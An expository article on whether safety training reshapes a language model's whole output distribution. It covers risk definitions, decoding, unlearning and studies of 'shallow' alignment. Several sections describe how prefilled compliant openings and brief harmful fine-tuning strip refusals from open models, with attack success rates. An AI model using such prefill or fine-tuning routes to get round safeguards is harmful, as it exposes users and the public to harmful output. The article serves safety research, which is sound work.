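# Does safety training change a language model's whole output distribution or only its likeliest answers?

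## How a language model's answers form a probability distribution

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, then turn it into an assistant like ChatGPT or Claude by training it on instructions, example answers and ratings. Safety training is the part of this later training that makes the model decline requests for harmful help or answer them safely. The model assigns a probability to every answer it could give, so safety training moves probability away from harmful answers and toward refusals and safe replies. How much people can conclude from a safety test depends on how far this shift extends across all the possible answers.

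### Tokens and whole answers

A model reads and writes text in tokens: words, pieces of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. At each step the network takes the prompt and whatever part of the answer already exists, and computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary to come next. These probabilities sum to one. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on how developers train models after the first stage, gives the rule that joins them into the probability of a whole text. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, it reads

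$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given all the earlier tokens. This is called the autoregressive factorization. A special token marks the end of the text, so short and long answers belong to the same distribution. The output distribution for a prompt is the set of these probabilities, one for each possible answer.

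The product of the token probabilities shrinks quickly as an answer gets longer. An answer of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability of about 0.000027, or one in 38,000. No single wording of a refusal therefore has much probability, even in a model that almost always refuses. The chance of a refusal is the sum of the probabilities of every possible wording, and the chance of a harmful answer is a sum of the same kind. The number of possible answers multiplies with every added token, so nobody can add up these sums term by term. Researchers instead estimate them by drawing samples and counting how many are refusals or harmful answers.

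The number of plausible next tokens also varies by position. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, distinguished peaked positions, where one or a few tokens hold nearly all the probability, from flat ones, where tens or hundreds of tokens are reasonable continuations. A single unlikely token early in an answer can lead to an answer quite unlike the usual one.

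### Decoding: from probabilities to text

The network outputs only probabilities for the next token, and a decoding method picks a token from them. The simplest method, as *Reverse-Engineering Decoding Strategies Given Blackbox Access to a Language Generation System* (2023) describes, is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token and so gives the same answer each time a prompt is run. The alternative is to draw the next token at random according to the probabilities, so a second run can give a different answer.

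Most systems that sample also adjust the probabilities first. Temperature, written $\tau$ here, rescales the raw scores $u_i$ that the network gives to the tokens before they become probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(u_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/\tau)}.$$

Temperatures below 1 sharpen the distribution, and temperatures above 1 flatten it. Top-k sampling keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to one. Top-p sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced as nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. The table shows an invented case in which a model has received a harmful request and only three first tokens are possible.

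| First token | Temperature 1 | Greedy | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 2 | Top-k with k = 2, or top-p with p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I" | 0.900 | 1 | 0.993 | 0.684 | 0.928 |
| "Sorry" | 0.070 | 0 | 0.006 | 0.191 | 0.072 |
| "Sure" | 0.030 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.125 | 0 |

In this case, top-k and top-p both give "Sure" a probability of zero during sampling, but the network still assigns it 3%, so someone who runs the same network with other settings can still draw it. The two methods differ at a position with a hundred equally likely nouns, where top-p at 0.95 keeps 95 of them and top-k still keeps two.

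Developers cut off unlikely tokens to improve the quality of the text. In 2019 experiments on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, Holtzman and colleagues found that searching for the most probable text produced endless repetition, while sampling from the unmodified distribution produced incoherent text. They attributed the incoherence to an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens, each improbable but together drawn too often. Sampling is still the normal way to run a model. Lambert reports that evaluators almost always set the temperature above zero for models that write out their reasoning before they answer, because these models perform best that way.

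Greedy decoding can also miss the likeliest answer, because it picks the likeliest token at each step. Suppose one first token has probability 0.6 and its best continuation has probability 0.5, while another first token has probability 0.4 and a continuation with probability 0.9. The second answer is likelier (0.36 against 0.30), but greedy decoding never finds it. A more serious limitation for safety work is that the greedy answer carries almost no information about the other answers. *Entropy Regularization* (2026), which concerns training on verified solutions, notes that two models can produce identical greedy text yet differ enormously in the probability they place on wrong answers. Sampling does estimate that probability, but only for the temperature in use, since each temperature defines its own distribution.

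Testers do not always control these settings. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) requested greedy decoding from every model it covered, but 33 of them rejected or ignored the temperature setting, so each of their responses was one random draw from the provider's own configuration. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test for discrimination by AI agents, found that its hosted models behaved like models sampled at temperatures of perhaps 0.5 to 0.9. Even its greedy reference runs varied slightly because of rounding and the way servers group requests. Identical calls gave the same action 99.5% of the time and the same score 97.3% of the time.

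### Refusals, prefills and harm judges

A base model has been through only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to continue text. In Lambert's example, a base model may continue the prompt "What is the capital of France?" with more questions about capitals, whereas a model with instruction training answers that it is Paris. A safety-trained model has had further training to refuse harmful requests or answer them safely. It generates a refusal token by token, like any other answer. Safety training can also make a model refuse harmless requests. Meta's Llama 2 chat models became known for this in 2023, when a common test was whether a model would explain how to "kill" a process on a Linux computer. Chat products often add filters that screen prompts and answers, but these are separate from the model and don't change its output distribution.

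Software wraps each message in a conversation in special markers that show who is speaking, and the last marker before the model starts opens the assistant's turn. A prefill is text that someone places after that marker, as though the model had already written it, and the model continues from there. The prefill fixes the first few tokens and the model supplies the remaining factors in the factorization, so a prefill gives access to a region of the distribution that ordinary sampling might reach very rarely.

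Researchers count harmful answers with a harm judge, a classifier that reads a request and an answer and decides whether the answer is harmful. The judge is usually another language model. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used a judge from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests. It gives each answer one of five scores from 0 to 1, and they counted answers scoring 0.75 or more as harmful. The count depends on that threshold.

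The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the model gives a harmful answer under a stated test condition. The condition has to include the requests, any prefill, the decoding settings, the number of samples and the judge. Suppose a test draws one answer per request and finds a rate of 2%. The model might always answer 2% of the requests harmfully and never the rest, or it might have a 2% chance of answering each request harmfully. One sample per request is not enough to distinguish these cases. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from 2024, and found that one run agreed with the result of five runs in 98.7% of cases at temperature 0, but in 90.3% at temperature 1. Temperature 0 means greedy decoding, so the high agreement there shows only that the greedy answer is stable. Even if that answer is a refusal, harmful answers could still have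 almost any probability among those that greedy decoding skips.

### Measuring how much a distribution has changed

The usual measure of the gap between two distributions is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same outcomes it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{i} P(i) \log \frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}.$$

It is zero when the two are identical and grows as they separate. Take a request with two possible outcomes, refusal and harmful answer, and a base model $Q$ that gives each a probability of 0.5. After safety training the model $P$ refuses with probability 0.99. With natural logarithms,

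$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = 0.99 \log\frac{0.99}{0.5} + 0.01 \log\frac{0.01}{0.5} \approx 0.676 - 0.039 = 0.637.$$

The order matters, because $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, P)$ is about 1.61. If training continues until the harmful answer has a probability of 0.0001, a hundred times lower, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q)$ rises only from 0.637 to 0.692, and it could never exceed 0.693 however rare the harmful answer became. A developer who watched only that number would hardly be able to tell whether the harmful answer had become a hundred times rarer.

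The divergence between two models' whole answers is a sum with one term per token position, because the logarithm of a product is a sum. Each term compares the models' next-token probabilities at that position, averaged over possible beginnings of the answer, with each beginning weighted by how likely model $P$ is to write it. Researchers can use these terms to see where in an answer a trained model departs from its base model. When $P$ is the trained model, a harmful beginning that it almost never writes has almost no weight in the average.

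### Three forms of safety training

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest form. Developers collect harmful requests together with suitable refusals, which people or other models have written, and train the model to predict the refusals. With $D$ for the collection and $\theta$ for the model's parameters, the quantity to minimize is

$$L_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})\right].$$

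This is the same loss as in pretraining, except that it leaves out the prompt's tokens. During this training, the model learns only from written examples and generates nothing itself. Harmful answers don't appear in the loss, so they lose probability only because the probabilities of all answers must sum to one. The formula doesn't specify which harmful answers should lose it.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) works on the model's own samples. In the classic version people compare pairs of answers, developers fit a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices, and the language model then writes answers and receives scores for them. A penalty on the KL divergence keeps the model close to where it started. Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, states the safety case with a harm function that scores a complete answer from 0 to 1. The objective to minimize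 is

$$H(\theta) = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P_\theta}\big[\mathrm{Harm}(y)\big] + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_\theta \,\|\, P_{\mathrm{base}}\big),$$

where a larger $\lambda$ means a stronger aversion to harm. In practice, Lambert notes, the penalty most often refers to the instruction-trained model instead of the base model. As written, the first term covers every possible answer in proportion to its probability. Training can only estimate it from the answers it draws, and if it draws a few dozen per prompt, a harmful answer with a probability of one in 100,000 will almost certainly never appear and never receive a bad score of its own. Lambert counts it among the strengths of this method that updates stay near what the model already tends to write and disturb the rest of the distribution little. That protects useful skills, and it might equally protect rare harmful answers.

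Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), dispenses with the reward model and the sampling. It relies on an exact solution of the KL-penalized objective to turn preferences directly into a loss. The data are fixed pairs, each with a chosen answer $y_c$, such as a refusal, and a rejected answer $y_r$, such as a harmful reply:

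$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{P_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{P_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{P_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{P_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, $P_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss ties the new model to that copy. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL constraint as implicit in this use of the reference model. Unlike supervised fine-tuning, DPO trains against specific harmful answers. But the loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. If the log-probability of the chosen answer falls by 1 and that of the rejected answer by 3, the gap widens by 2 and the loss improves, although both answers have become less likely. Lambert reports that this happens often, and that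 some researchers suspect the lost probability moves to answers that appear nowhere in the training data. Whether those answers are safe then depends on luck or on how well the training generalizes.

Developers usually combine these forms. They now start with supervised fine-tuning and then add several rounds of the others. Some versions of DPO draw new pairs of answers from the model during training. The leading companies do not publish the full details of their methods.

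All of a language model's possible answers share the network's parameters, so training it on some refusals also changes the probabilities of answers that nobody wrote, sampled or paired. Safety training may change these probabilities a lot, making harmful answers improbable in every wording, at every position and after every beginning. Or it may change little beyond the answers covered by training and testing, which are the most likely ones and their first few words, and leave the rest of the distribution much as it was in the base model. We would expect the model to refuse a harmful request asked once in either case, so a single refusal doesn't show how much of the distribution changed.

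## What it means to change the whole distribution

People who call a model safe may mean that its most likely answer to a harmful request is harmless, that its harmful answers have little total probability, or that it stays safe after an answer has begun badly. A model can do well by one of these standards and badly by another, so each needs its own definition.

### Three definitions and a fourth dimension

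Write $h(x,y)=1$ if the harm judge counts answer $y$ to prompt $x$ as harmful, and $h(x,y)=0$ if not. Let $y^*$ be the greedy answer, with tokens

$$y^*_t=\arg\max_{v}P(v\mid x,y^*_1,\dots,y^*_{t-1}).$$

Under the usual test, the likeliest answer $y^*$ is safe when $h(x,y^*)=0$. Nobody can find the true likeliest answer by search, so the test uses the answer from greedy decoding instead.

Query risk is the probability that one sampled answer is harmful:

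$$R(x)=\Pr_{y\sim P(\cdot\mid x)}\big[h(x,y)=1\big]=\sum_{y:\,h(x,y)=1}P(y\mid x).$$

The name comes from Angell and colleagues. Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, define nearly the same sum, but over answers cut off at a fixed number of tokens, so harm that would come later doesn't count. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, let $h$ take any value from 0 to 1 and consider the probability that the next sample scores above a chosen threshold. When some answers are partly harmful, this probability can differ between models with the same average score. Suppose one model gives a fully harmful answer in 1% of cases, another gives an answer scoring 0.25 in 4% of cases, and both are otherwise harmless. Both models have an average score of 0.01, but at a threshold of 0.75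 the query risk is 1% for the first model and zero for the second.

Risk after a prefix is the probability that the finished answer is harmful, given that its first $k$ tokens are a particular text $z$:

$$R(x\mid z)=\Pr\big[h(x,y)=1 \,\big|\, y_1,\dots,y_k=z\big].$$

It makes no difference to this formula whether the model wrote $z$ or someone supplied it as a prefill. Young works with the same quantity under the name "conditional expected harm", and proves that its average over the beginnings the model itself writes is the query risk:

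$$R(x)=\sum_{z}P(z\mid x)\,R(x\mid z).$$

No term in this sum is negative, so none can exceed the total, which gives $R(x\mid z)\le R(x)/P(z\mid x)$. If the model writes a beginning half the time, the risk after it is at most twice the query risk. But the risk after a beginning that the model writes once in a million answers can be 1 even when the query risk is only one in a million. A low query risk therefore tightly limits the risk after common beginnings but barely limits it after rare ones.

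A single figure for risk after a prefix depends on which prefixes are chosen. Young takes them from a separate distribution instead of from the model. Young calls a model "recoverable" if, at every position up to a stated depth, it gives at least a minimum probability to tokens that begin a refusal. The prefixes should end before the harm horizon, the position in an answer after which later tokens no longer affect whether it counts as harmful. If a prefill already contains a complete set of dangerous instructions, the finished answer is harmful whatever the model adds, so the risk would be 1 for any model.

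All three definitions apply to one prompt at a time, and so do the statistical guarantees that Scholten and colleagues derive. The range of prompts is a fourth dimension. One can average the query risk over a distribution $D$ of prompts, or take the worst case in a set $X$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[R(x)\big]\qquad\text{or}\qquad \max_{x\in X}R(x).$$

The average suits ordinary use if $D$ resembles what people actually ask. The maximum suits an attacker who keeps rephrasing, and Kapoor and colleagues take it over all the prompts the attacker has tried. If 999 prompts have no risk and one has a risk of 0.5, the average is 0.0005 and the maximum is 0.5. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent paraphrases of one request could change query risk by several orders of magnitude.

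### Two toy models

Take two imaginary models whose first token either refuses or complies, and assume that a refusing start never leads to harm.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a refusing start | 0.999 | 0.55 |
| Probability of a compliant start | 0.001 | 0.45 |
| Greedy answer | Refusal | Refusal |
| Risk after a compliant start | 0.9 | 0.02 |
| Query risk | 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.0009 | 0.45 × 0.02 = 0.009 |

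The two models are indistinguishable under greedy decoding. B is ten times riskier than A in ordinary sampling but 45 times safer after a compliant start. Which model does less harm overall depends on the share $f$ of harmful requests that come with a prefilled compliant start. Model A's overall risk is $0.0009(1-f)+0.9f$, and Model B's is $0.009(1-f)+0.02f$. These are equal at $f\approx 0.009$, so B does less harm when more than about 1% of harmful requests come with such a prefill.

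Raising the temperature can also make A riskier than B. At temperature 2, the first-token probabilities become proportional to their square roots, which raises A's chance of a compliant start from 0.001 to 0.031 and B's only from 0.45 to 0.475. If the later token probabilities stay the same, A's query risk is now 0.028 and B's is 0.0095. A was safer at temperature 1 only because it rarely began to comply, and flattening the distribution makes it begin to comply more often.

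The greedy answer can also make a model look less safe than it is. Suppose nineteen first tokens that begin a refusal have a probability of 4.9% each, and one that begins a compliant answer has 6.9%. Greedy decoding picks the compliant token, although the model refuses in 93.1% of its sampled answers.

Real models show the same kind of gap. Kapoor and colleagues found a roughly hundredfold difference in the probability of harm among four small open models that gave no harmful greedy answers. The assumption that answers are always safe if they start with a refusal is less realistic. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) showed that a short harmful passage inserted into a refusal can turn the rest of the answer harmful, even after many tokens of refusing. In Model A, a risk of 0.001 after a refusing start would more than double the query risk,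 from 0.0009 to 0.0019, because nearly all the model's answers start that way.

### Hard cases for the definitions

Some answers open with an apology and then give the harmful instructions anyway. These count as harmful because $h$ applies to the whole answer. A test that only looks for refusal phrases would count them as refusals and so underestimate the query risk for any model that answers this way. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) used such a test, which counted any answer containing "I'm sorry" as a refusal, and added a separate classifier for harmful content because of the method's known limits. The judge instructions in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) count an answer as compliance if it expresses concern but still gives the requested content.

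The reverse case is an answer that begins "Sure" and then offers only generalities. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) instructed its human raters to label an answer as a refusal if it looks helpful but withholds the core information. A harm judge should likewise give it $h=0$, and most of Model B's compliant answers could be of this sort. Young's recoverability scores it differently, because a model that rambles harmlessly after a bad start never produces the opening of a refusal. None of the formulas shows whether an answer is useless because training taught the model to hold something back or because the model doesn't know enough to be dangerous. The risk is equally low in both cases, but if the model merely lacks knowledge, the risk could rise once a user supplies the missing facts in the prompt.

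Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, describe an extreme case. Let $a$ be a particular harmful answer, with first token $a_1$ and remainder $a_{>1}$. Training sets $P(a_1\mid x)=0$ and leaves $P(a_{>1}\mid x,a_1)=1$. Then

$$P(a\mid x)=P(a_1\mid x)\,P(a_{>1}\mid x,a_1)=0\times 1=0.$$

The answer no longer appears in ordinary sampling, but prefilling a single token makes the model produce it with certainty. This is the limiting case of Model A. Ordinary probability theory leaves probabilities undefined when they are conditional on an impossible event, but a language model still has them because the network computes next-token probabilities for any text it is given. Sampling from the prompt alone could never reveal this conditional probability.

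In a milder version, Model A changes so that only 2% of its compliant starts turn harmful, as in Model B. The risk after a compliant start falls 45-fold, but the query risk falls by just 0.00088. A few hundred samples from each version would probably include no compliant starts. The change is small if "the whole distribution" means most of the probability, but large if it includes what the model does after rare starts.

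Qi and colleagues propose keeping the probability of the rest of a harmful answer, $P(a_{>k}\mid x,a_1,\dots,a_k)$, low after every prefix length $k$, or at least every length up to a large one. This is close to requiring a low risk after every prefix, but it applies only to the rest of one particular text. A model could stop writing that text and continue with a harmful paraphrase, which the sum in $R(x\mid z)$ would include.

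Distance from the base model is another way to describe how deep a change goes. Lyu and colleagues call safety training shallow if the trained model closely matches the safe training data at the first few positions and closely matches the base model at late ones. Their definition doesn't mention harm. Qi and colleagues point out that KL divergence, a measure of this distance, can't show whether a model has moved toward safety. A model trained to give its harmful answers in verse would differ from its base model at every position but be no safer. Closeness to the base model isn't always dangerous either, since a base model that never learned anything harmful would have nothing harmful to continue with.

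### Suppression and erasure

Training can make harmful answers less likely while leaving the model able to write them, or it can erase the knowledge behind them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, reports the view that safety fine-tuning often acts as a suppressive "wrapper" around capabilities that remain in place. It contrasts this with methods that limit what the model learns in pretraining. The survey adds that even a model without the knowledge may get it through outside tools such as online search.

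Much of the evidence on this distinction comes from machine unlearning, the attempt to make a trained model forget something. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) sorts results into three levels. At the lowest, the model no longer produces the material under standard prompts. At the next, its internal traces of the material are weaker but not gone. The highest is true forgetting, which would hold up even against people with full access to the model's parameters. The survey calls this an open challenge. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) reports that most approximate unlearning methods only suppress information, which it could still recover from the models' middle layers even when the models passed output tests. In *Leak@k* (2025), models that had supposedly forgotten a fact behaved much like Model A. Once sampling produced the first sensitive token, the next ones became far more probable.

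Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve "unlearning" for a stricter standard. A model has unlearned a set of data only if it is approximately indistinguishable from a model retrained without that data. By this standard, a lower probability for a forbidden answer is not always better, because the retrained model might still infer part of that answer from its remaining training data. A model that refuses every question on the subject therefore differs from the retrained one. Yoon and colleagues classify refusal training as a matter of policy because it targets what the model should say rather than which data it should have been trained on.

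Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether training a model to give the right outputs is enough to remove a capability. They trained a small model of 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second one, the "oracle", on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the oracle's next-token probabilities on both languages, until the KL divergence between the two was close to zero. Judged by its outputs, the bilingual model had lost its Korean. But when the researchers trained both models on Korean text for 500 steps, the bilingual model relearned the language much faster than the oracle learned it. A third model, trained from random parameters to match the oracle in the same way, was about as slow as the oracle. The researchers found the same pattern in arithmetic when they tried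 to remove multiplication and division.

The comparison with the randomly started copy makes this result convincing. Both copies had learned to match the oracle's outputs, so the head start must come mainly from something the bilingual model kept in its parameters. The models were small and the skills artificial, and relearning requires someone who can train the model further. Against people who can only write prompts, draw samples or supply a prefill, suppressing a skill across the whole distribution would protect about as well as erasing it. Suppression would give much less protection once the parameters are public, because anyone could then retrain the model.

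Erasure doesn't have to produce refusals. A model that never learned how to make a poison could try to answer every request for instructions and still have a query risk near zero.

### Why zero is not a sensible standard

The softmax function turns a model's raw scores into probabilities using exponentials, which are always positive. Every token therefore has a positive probability at every position, and so does every finite answer. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) notes that this holds even for strings of tokens that the model's tokenizer would never produce. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and the highest and lowest raw scores differ by 30, the least likely token has a probability of at least $e^{-30}/100{,}000$, or about $10^{-18}$. An answer made of 100 such tokens could have a probability as low as $10^{-1800}$, which is too small for anyone to ever sample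 the answer but is not zero. Even a model that passed Yoon and colleagues' test of unlearning would give harmful answers some probability, because the retrained model does.

A more useful standard sets the tolerable risk according to the number of requests. Angell and colleagues give the example of a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million risk of a harmful answer. The expected number of harmful answers is one a day, and the chance of at least one on any day is $1-(1-10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000}$, about 63%. To keep the chance of any harmful answer in a year below 1% at this volume, the risk per query would have to stay below about three in 100 billion. With a million harmful requests a day, Model A would give about 900 harmful answers a day and Model B about 9,000.

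The risk after a prefix depends on the number of requests in which someone other than the model has written the start of the answer. If there are ten such requests a day, all with compliant starts, Model A adds nine harmful answers a day and Model B adds one every five days.

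## Evidence that the change sits in the first few tokens

The invented Model A almost always refused, but it gave a harmful answer nine times out of ten when the answer had already begun with compliance. In 2024 Qi and colleagues found much the same pattern in two real open models with about seven billion parameters each, Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat and Google's Gemma-7B-IT. They introduced the term "shallow safety alignment" for training that changes a base model's distribution mainly over the first few tokens of an answer, just enough to start a refusal.

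The idea grew out of work on assistants in general. In 2023 Zhou and colleagues proposed the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that the training that turns a base model into an assistant changes little more than the format it uses with users. Zhang and Wu found that fine-tuned models pick up topic and style mostly at the beginning of a text. Lin and colleagues compared base models with their assistant versions token by token and found that the differences vanished later in the text, which led them to ask whether fine-tuning was necessary at all. Qi and colleagues credit all three, and added measurements on harmful requests and an experiment in which they manipulated the first tokens directly.

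### What a refusal opening does to a base model

Safety-trained models refuse in very similar words. On HEx-PHI, a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories, Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its answers, and Gemma-7B-IT opened with "I am unable" in 96.7%. To test how much safety these openings provide on their own, Qi and colleagues prefilled the two base models' answers with a refusal opening and let the models continue. GPT-4 scored the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful.

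| Opening supplied | Harmful answers, Llama-2-7B base | Harmful answers, Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The safety-trained versions gave harmful answers in 0% of cases (Llama) and 2.1% (Gemma) with no opening supplied. The shorter openings probably work less well because they allow more continuations. For example, "I cannot" can also begin "I cannot stress enough how easy this is".

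The risk after a refusing start was therefore already low in the base models. This makes sense because people who write "I apologize, but I cannot" rarely go on to do what they were asked, and pretraining data includes a lot of such text. If a developer only made a base model almost certain to open with that phrase, the model would look almost as safe in ordinary use as the official chat version. Lyu and colleagues later measured how readily base models continue a given answer, whether it is a refusal or a harmful reply. In both Llama-2-7B and the newer Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the answer's next token rose sharply after the first few positions for both kinds of answer.

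These percentages are weak evidence about rare answers because Qi and colleagues sampled with top-p at 0.6. If one first token held more than 60% of the probability, sampling always picked it. A chat model that opens nearly every refusal with "I" would then start with "I" every time. Its 0% is therefore close to a greedy result, and a compliant opening with a probability of 1% or even 10% would not have affected it.

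### Where the trained model departs from its base

The refusal-opening test proves that a shortcut exists, but not that safety training takes it. To check that, Qi and colleagues had to compare each chat model with its base along harmful text, which the chat models hardly ever write. They let a jailbroken copy of GPT-3.5-Turbo write a harmful answer $a$ to each of the 330 instructions. Then they gave the same text to both models and computed, at each position $k$,

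$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\mathrm{chat}}(\cdot\mid x,a_1,\dots,a_{k-1})\,\big\|\,P_{\mathrm{base}}(\cdot\mid x,a_1,\dots,a_{k-1})\big).$$

Because the text is fixed, the measurement gives harmful beginnings full weight, even if the chat model would rarely write them. In both model families, the divergence was far higher at the first few positions than at later ones. After the first few words of a harmful answer, the chat model's next-token probabilities were much closer to those of a model without any safety training.

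If safety training mainly changes the first few tokens, a chat model that is already a few words into a harmful answer should often continue it. The researchers prefilled the opening tokens of the same harmful answers and let the chat models finish. With nothing prefilled, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave no harmful answers. The rate was 42.1% with 5 tokens prefilled, 51.5% with 10, and 57.0% with 40, then fell to 47.9% with 160. Most of the rise comes from the first five tokens, roughly where the KL divergence is highest.

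The curve also levels off well short of 100%. After 40 tokens of harmful text, 43% of the finished answers still missed the judge's top score. Some of that gap may come from effects of safety training beyond the opening tokens. Some surely comes from the underlying model's limited ability or tendency to give such answers, since the Llama base model reached the top score on only 68.6% of the instructions without any prefill.

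### How quickly fine-tuning undoes the refusals

Anyone who can fine-tune a safety-trained model can remove its refusals, and earlier work had shown that a few harmful examples are enough. Qi and colleagues looked at where in the answer the refusals are lost. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers and tested it after every two gradient steps (parameter updates). The share of harmful answers on HEx-PHI rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

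The researchers then split the training loss by token position. Loss is high for improbable tokens, and the chat model gives compliant openings very low probability, so the loss and the gradient, which sets the size of the update, were both much larger on the first few tokens of the harmful answers than on the rest. After a few steps, the fine-tuned model differed from the original chat model mostly at those positions. The researchers measured this difference on answers written by the fine-tuned model, so the larger difference at early positions is not specific to text written by GPT-3.5-Turbo.

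Fine-tuning on harmless data can have a similar but milder effect. On a dialogue-summarization dataset, the rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.1% within 10 steps, but only to 25.5% after more than 600. On a dataset of database queries, the rate was 13.6% after 10 steps and 14.9% at the end. The gradients were again largest on the first tokens. Qi and colleagues hypothesize that the chat model had learned to open harmless answers with phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", whereas the new data went straight to the answer. The large updates needed to unlearn those openings may also have damaged the refusal openings. The timing is consistent with this, since nearly all the loss of safety came while the gradients on the first tokens were at their largest.

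### Holding the first five tokens in place

So far the evidence is a matter of coincidence. The models differ most at the start, and fine-tuning changes the start most, but the early tokens could in principle be moving without deciding anything. Qi and colleagues tested this with a training objective that resists change at chosen positions:

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{2}{\beta_t}\log\sigma\!\left(\beta_t\log\frac{P_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})}{P_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})}\right)\right].$$

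$P_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the safety-trained model. The form resembles DPO, except that it works token by token and has no rejected answer. Its effect is easiest to see in the gradient, which equals the ordinary fine-tuning gradient for each token multiplied by a weight. If $\rho$ is the factor by which the token's probability has grown since training began, the weight is

$$w_t=\frac{2}{1+\rho^{\beta_t}}.$$

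At the start, $\rho=1$ and the weight is 1, so training proceeds as usual. If a token's probability grows tenfold, the weight falls to 2/101, or about 0.02, with $\beta_t=2$, and training on that token nearly stops. With $\beta_t=0.1$ the weight is still 0.89. A compliant opening that starts at one in 100,000 can grow tenfold and still almost never appear, so a large $\beta_t$ keeps it rare, while a small one lets its probability follow the training data. The researchers set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth, and 0.1 for the rest.

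With the constraint, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers 4.6% of the time after fine-tuning on the 100 harmful examples, compared with 88.9% under the ordinary objective. For Gemma, the rates were 1.9% and 81.6%. The models could still learn harmless tasks. Llama scored 50.1 on the summarization data with the constraint and 51.7 without it. The difference was larger on grade-school mathematics, where Llama answered 37.4% of problems correctly with the constraint and 41.7% without it, but Gemma did no worse there with the constraint.

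The most telling comparison is with a run that used $\beta_t=0.1$ at every position. It treated all tokens after the fifth as before and loosened the constraint only on the first five, and the rate of harmful answers rose to 86.2%. The attack therefore depended on changing the model's predictions for the first five tokens. A KL profile cannot establish this, because it only shows where two finished models differ. Constraining every token strongly, with $\beta_t=2$ throughout, also kept the rate of harmful answers low (0.5%), but it interfered more with harmless learning. The summarization score reached only 42.5 and accuracy on the mathematics problems fell to 2.1%, although the model still learned the database queries fairly well (92.6, against 99.1 with the ordinary objective).

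The 4.6% rate depends on a warm-up, in which the updates start small and grow over the first ten steps. Without it the rate was 29.1%, because the weights all start at 1 and the first few updates can break the refusals before the constraint takes hold. A second attack trains the model to describe itself as an absolutely obedient agent, and it succeeded 79.5% of the time with ordinary fine-tuning. The constraint lowered that only to 69.6% without the warm-up, but to 8.1% with it. Warm-up alone lowered it to 44.8%, but did not lower the rate for the attack that used harmful examples.

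The ablations also cover only uniform constraints and constraints that are strongest at the start. A strong constraint on later tokens, such as the eleventh to fifteenth, would have been a useful control. The 4.6% rate covers only answers that the model begins itself. The training data still pushed the later tokens toward harmful content almost at full strength, so the model may have become more dangerous when an answer starts harmfully, even though its ordinary answers stayed safe.

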